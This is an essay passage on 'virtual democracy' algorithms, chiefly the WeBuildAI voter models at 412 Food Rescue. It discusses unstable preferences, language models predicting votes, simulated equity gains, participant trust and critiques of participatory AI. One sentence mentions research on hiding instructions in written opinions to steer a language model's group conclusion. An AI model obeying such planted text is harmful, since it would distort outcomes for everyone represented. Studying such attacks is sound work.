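In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern and considered how to respond to it. They followed 404 people over three to five sessions of kidney questions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models made 5% to 16% more errors for the least stable people than for the most stable, and errors for the unstable group grew over time. Some people came to rely on fewer factors over the sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. A model should ignore changes that come from tiredness, but if someone has reconsidered and changed their view, the old model no longer represents them. Pairwise answers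 alone aren't enough to tell which has happened.

In the food study, one driver at first favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others, then decided while writing a rule that size should not count at all. That looks like a considered change of mind, and WeBuildAI handled it well by letting the driver retrain the model afterwards. Theorem 1, by contrast, assumes that each voter has one true ranking, which the predictions can get wrong.

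Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about the same kind of kidney decision for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Four people changed their minds during the interview. Half of the participants used cut-offs or other non-linear rules, such as treating one child and two children as equally good reasons to save a parent. Others made one factor depend on another, so that a patient's children counted only if they were young. A weighted sum of separate factors can't represent either kind of rule exactly. It may still predict most of a person's choices, as the best models at the food charity did, but using a rule that the person might not accept.

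### Letting language models predict the votes

A language model can take in reasons as well as choices. It could apply a statement like "children only matter if they're young" without anyone building a factor for it. It can also evaluate options that no one has turned into lists of numbers.

In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz, Procaccia and colleagues use a language model to predict people's preferences, and relate the idea to virtual democracy. They asked 100 people in the United States to describe their views on abortion policy in their own words. The model then predicted how far each person would agree with statements they hadn't seen, and also wrote new statements. An algorithm used both abilities to pick five statements to represent the whole group. When the researchers showed the five to a new sample of 100 people and assigned one to each, 84 said that theirs captured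 their view excellently or exceptionally. This is a good result for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how often the individual predictions were right.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests individual predictions more directly, with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between pairs drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and two coauthors trained six language models on some of these choices and on facts about each person, such as age and political orientation, then had the models predict the remaining choices. The models tended to beat a rule that assumes left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always pick Bolsonaro's. That rule is easy to beat, but the models, which included LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were also far weaker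 than current ones.

Using a language model to get better predictions would have drawbacks. Participants at the food charity could look at a graph of their model, find a pattern they disagreed with, and reject it. A language model has no such graph. If one language model predicts everyone's votes, any bias it has will also push all the votes in the same direction, and the Borda count can't average out that kind of error. Unlike a list of eight weights, a language model reads text, so people can try to manipulate it with text. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis also studies attacks in which someone hides instructions in a written opinion to steer the group's conclusion.

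## Did the algorithm distribute food better, and was it used?

Lee and colleagues tested the finished system by replaying five months of records from 412 Food Rescue. Between March and August 2018, the charity handled 1,760 donations from 169 donors, and 380 organisations were eligible to receive them. For each donation, Lee and colleagues removed organisations that didn't take that type of food or wouldn't be open for at least two hours between the call and 6 pm. The 23 voter models then voted on the rest. The researchers compared the results with the dispatchers' actual choices and with a random draw.

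The charity wanted to spread donations more evenly, because 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of them. Lee and colleagues attribute this to habit rather than policy, since busy dispatchers tend to remember the organisations they used recently.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
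| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation gets them all. It is the average difference between two organisations' donation counts, divided by twice the average count and multiplied by 100. Organisations received about 4.6 donations on average, so two picked at random would differ by about 6.3 donations under the dispatchers and 3.9 under the algorithm.

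The random draw scored 32, so it was more even than the algorithm. But it did not account for need, while the algorithm sent noticeably more food to neighbourhoods where about half the residents are poor. The index also treats all organisations alike. If a pantry with 500 clients and an after-school programme with 20 get the same number of donations, the amount of food per client will be very different.

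The charity had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives, but the median trip got shorter. The algorithm could improve on the dispatchers in both equity and distance, so the test gives less evidence about how well it handles donations for which need and distance conflict.

### Was voting responsible for the improvement?

The comparison favours the algorithm because the simulated organisations accept every donation, while the dispatchers' record reflects refusals and unanswered calls. Food Rescue Hero, which runs the software platform that 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers use, says that on a busy day a donation may go to the first organisation that answers the phone, or to one that accepts whatever it is offered. The simulation also assumes that a volunteer will accept every trip and that the dispatcher will always follow the top recommendation, although the real screen shows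 twelve. Some of the algorithm's advantage might therefore disappear in practice.

Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the algorithm with a simple formula or with one person's voter model, either of which might have done about as well. All the participants favoured poorer areas over richer ones, and distance was among the top three factors for every stakeholder group, so most individual models would probably have shifted donations in the same direction. If a model also favours organisations that haven't received food lately, each delivery lowers the recipient's ranking, which spreads donations out even without voting.

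Other methods may produce similar gains. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) used data from 412 Food Rescue to develop a matching algorithm that they say was much fairer than the charity's existing practice. They don't mention stakeholder voting in their abstract.

Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024), in *Automating Food Drop*, describe an even simpler method for sending truckloads of rejected food to food banks in Indiana. (Psomas also coauthored both 2019 papers on virtual democracy.) The method compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has received less food per person served. At worst, the driver makes a round trip to the chosen food bank on top of the direct journey, so the route is at most three times as long as the shortest one that passes through any food bank. The three researchers prove that no algorithm with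 a better guarantee on distance can also guarantee meaningful fairness.

In the Indiana simulations, drivers travelled only 12% further than necessary on average, and food per person soon became nearly equal across food banks. The system went live in April 2024. If a food bank refuses a load, the system offers it to another, and calls in a person after the fifth rejection. Truckloads and food banks differ from carloads and pantries, so these results don't prove that the same rule would work in Pittsburgh, but the rule is the kind of baseline that the 2018 test lacked.

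Someone has to decide what even a simple rule should aim for. In Indiana, the researchers chose distance and food per person. In Pittsburgh, the stakeholders helped choose how to balance competing aims, which could make the result more legitimate even if the algorithm distributed food no better.

### What did the participants think?

The interviews give some evidence that taking part increases trust. All the participants said the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight became more sympathetic towards the charity, four of them because they had found out how hard the decisions are. Four felt more motivated to get involved.

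The employees made discoveries that were useful whether or not the models ever voted on a donation. When they compared their models, they found that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, and that they disagreed about how much poverty, income and access to fresh food should matter. They had also assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short trips, but some volunteers gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. One employee, F2, suspected that the staff had been hearing mainly from the volunteers who complained.

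Transparency had the opposite effect on V6, a volunteer who cared most about poverty, income and food access. V6 saw that the staff gave these factors less weight, concluded that they held different principles, and trusted the charity less. V6 also wondered whether other participants had put enough effort into their models, but still considered the algorithm fair and was glad that a person would make the final decision. Employees have 46% of the vote, so V6's concern about how their priorities would affect the outcome was reasonable.

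The positive findings are hard to attribute to virtual democracy in particular. The participants spent up to a year in the study, and the researchers who interviewed them had also built the system. One donor, D2, considered the algorithm fair partly because they had come to know and trust the researchers. The study had no comparison group, such as one that discussed the policy over the same period without building models. Several people liked the Borda count because it gave every organisation a score or seemed democratic, but three had trouble thinking of any alternative. The eight people who left early did not take part in the final interviews.

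### Who was missing?

The researchers replied to people in the order they volunteered for the study, while checking for a mix of roles and experience. All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. Of the 16 who answered a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Their median household income was $62,500, compared with about $41,000 in the neighbourhoods the recipient organisations serve.

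Lee and colleagues explain that the group resembled Pittsburgh's volunteers and nonprofit staff, and that they wanted detailed feedback from a small group first. That is a fair way to test a new tool but a weaker basis for a policy that affects thousands of people, especially when those who eat the food have no models of their own. The researchers also argue that clients know little about deliveries. That is a good reason to leave clients out of some discussions about logistics, but someone who relies on a pantry could still judge whether poverty should outweigh a longer drive, since the comparison questions described every factor on a separate page.

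The researchers acknowledged that food rescue volunteers need a car and free time, and that some clients lack regular access to email or a phone. They planned to recruit more people from minority groups, teach clients about the process so they could take part, and explore an open system that anyone could join and whose members could update their models at any time.

### Do predicted votes count as participation?

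In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed 80 projects and found that most consulted people about details without giving them much power. Only eight let stakeholders influence technical choices such as the type of model, its features or its objective. Of the 68 that collected people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once. By comparison, the food study was unusually thorough, because participants attended repeated sessions and had real influence over the algorithm's priorities.

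But Delgado and coauthors also use the food study as an example of an "algorithmic proxy", a model that stands in for a person. They object that such a model captures someone's values only as they were when it was trained. Participants could retrain their models during the study, but that helps only while retraining is still offered. None of the 80 projects let stakeholders decide not to use AI.

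In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) object that people who rank a fixed set of options can't ask for better ones. They studied San Francisco's school assignment system, in which families rank schools and an algorithm satisfies those rankings as efficiently as it can. Families without a car or time to research schools had fewer realistic choices, and the system made segregation worse. Similarly, a food pantry director who compares pairs of organisations can't propose buying a refrigerator for a pantry that can't store meat.

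The analogy is limited because parents rank schools for their own children, while the food charity's participants judged what would do the most good overall. Robertson and Salehi accept that combining preferences can build trust when stakeholders have fairly equal power, and cite WeBuildAI in support. But that system gives staff nearly half the vote and clients none, so it is questionable whether power is fairly equal there. Robertson and Salehi also recommend public discussion alongside preferences, and letting people say how much different factors matter to them as well as which options they prefer. The food study allowed the latter through hand-written rules. In a follow-up study of two school districts, *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, the format in which families had to state their preferences affected how meaningfully they could take part.

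Minorities may also lose out when the votes are combined. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analyse how the 2018 system averages everyone's weights. They consider a majority and a minority, each with a single list of weights that can be drawn as an arrow. The average lies between the two arrows, but closer to the majority's than the minority's share of the population would suggest. When the groups disagree, the fraction of cases the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

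Suppose the minority is 30% of the population. If the two groups' arrows are at right angles, the average lies 23° from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 23/90, or about 26%, of disputes. If the arrows are 150° apart, it wins only about 13%. These examples are calculated from the paper's model. If both groups misreport their preferences strategically, the results may never settle, and whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

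The food charity counts separate votes instead of averaging weights, but this doesn't necessarily help minorities. With only two options, the Borda count is majority rule, so a united 30% would lose every dispute. With hundreds of options, the minority has more influence, because options it ranks low lose points. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton discuss another method, which is to pick one voter at random to decide each case. The minority would then win about 30% of disputes, and no one would gain by lying, but the researchers think this method has serious flaws. They would prefer to combine voting with discussion that gives disadvantaged groups a real voice.

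The Borda count can also reward strategic voting, but Lee and colleagues consider manipulation virtually impossible in their system because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. A donation's location is unpredictable, but a pantry's size and neighbourhood stay the same between donations. A director who exaggerates the importance of those traits could gain a little every time, although a single recipient's model has only 3% of the vote. Lee and colleagues agree that someone should test this in practice.

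Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, question whether collecting people's preferences amounts to participatory design, and propose ten criteria for judging participation. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps 131 projects, raises the related concern of "participation-washing", or using consultation to make a system look more democratic than it is. *The Right to AI* (2025) is more positive and cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can align algorithms with local values. The interviews and simulation make that plausible, but neither shows how the system would affect a community that used it every day.

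### Did the charity adopt it?

The two 2019 papers describe the system's progress differently. Kahng and colleagues call it implemented. Lee and colleagues built it into the charity's existing software, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop, and their paper describes field deployment as the next step. Both accounts could be accurate if the software worked but dispatchers had not yet started to rely on it. There appears to be no public report that the planned deployment took place.

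It would not be unusual if the WeBuildAI algorithm had not stayed in use. In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), an interview study of participatory AI projects, three researchers reported that algorithms they had made for nonprofits were no longer used after the handover.

Part of the work led to a product, Suggested Nonprofits, which gives dispatchers a ranked list of recipients for each donation. Food Rescue Hero was already developing a way to recommend recipients in October 2023, when it released a searchable map of recipient organisations. It traces Suggested Nonprofits to a partnership with Min Kyung Lee, *WeBuildAI*'s first author, and Jonathan Lynn, both then at Carnegie Mellon. Together they identified the information that matters most when choosing a recipient.

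The tool first removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the type of food. It then moves organisations up the list if they are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while. Food Rescue Hero's description mentions no voter models, pairwise comparisons or voting. Like WeBuildAI, the tool aims to spread donations more fairly, uses some of the same factors, and gives a dispatcher a ranked list to choose from.

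The two ranking factors that Food Rescue Hero names, distance and time since the last donation, are the ones the charity's staff weighted most heavily in the study. The new tool leaves out the neighbourhood measures of need that V6 cared about. Food Rescue Hero wanted to include data on food insecurity but found that coverage varied too much between the regions it serves, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean that the staff's views prevailed. The tool also takes storage capacity into account, which the voter models left out.

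412 Food Rescue does use Suggested Nonprofits. Its lead dispatch coordinator, Logan Laizure, says the tool helps staff send food to newer and underserved organisations. Hannah Ridge, a director at Food Rescue Hero, reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites that received the fewest have doubled since the launch. That is encouraging, but Ridge gives no comparison group, and sites that start at the bottom often rise anyway, particularly if they had just joined or had been temporarily closed. The result also isn't evidence for virtual democracy if the tool doesn't use it.

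The record is much clearer for other tools at the charity. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* covers a system that chooses which volunteers to notify about a delivery. On past data, it raised the rate at which notifications reached the right volunteer from 44% to 73%. In a later randomised trial, it significantly increased the share of deliveries that volunteers claimed. Another tool uses a language model to sort volunteers' comments and suggest updates to their directions. The charity has used it since May 2025 to analyse more than 1,200 comments, according to *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

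Neither tool requires a separate model of each stakeholder. Keeping such models up to date could burden a small charity. An organiser at one told Raman and coauthors that it now deals with about 800 recipients and 500 donors. But no one has publicly explained why the later product leaves out the voter models.
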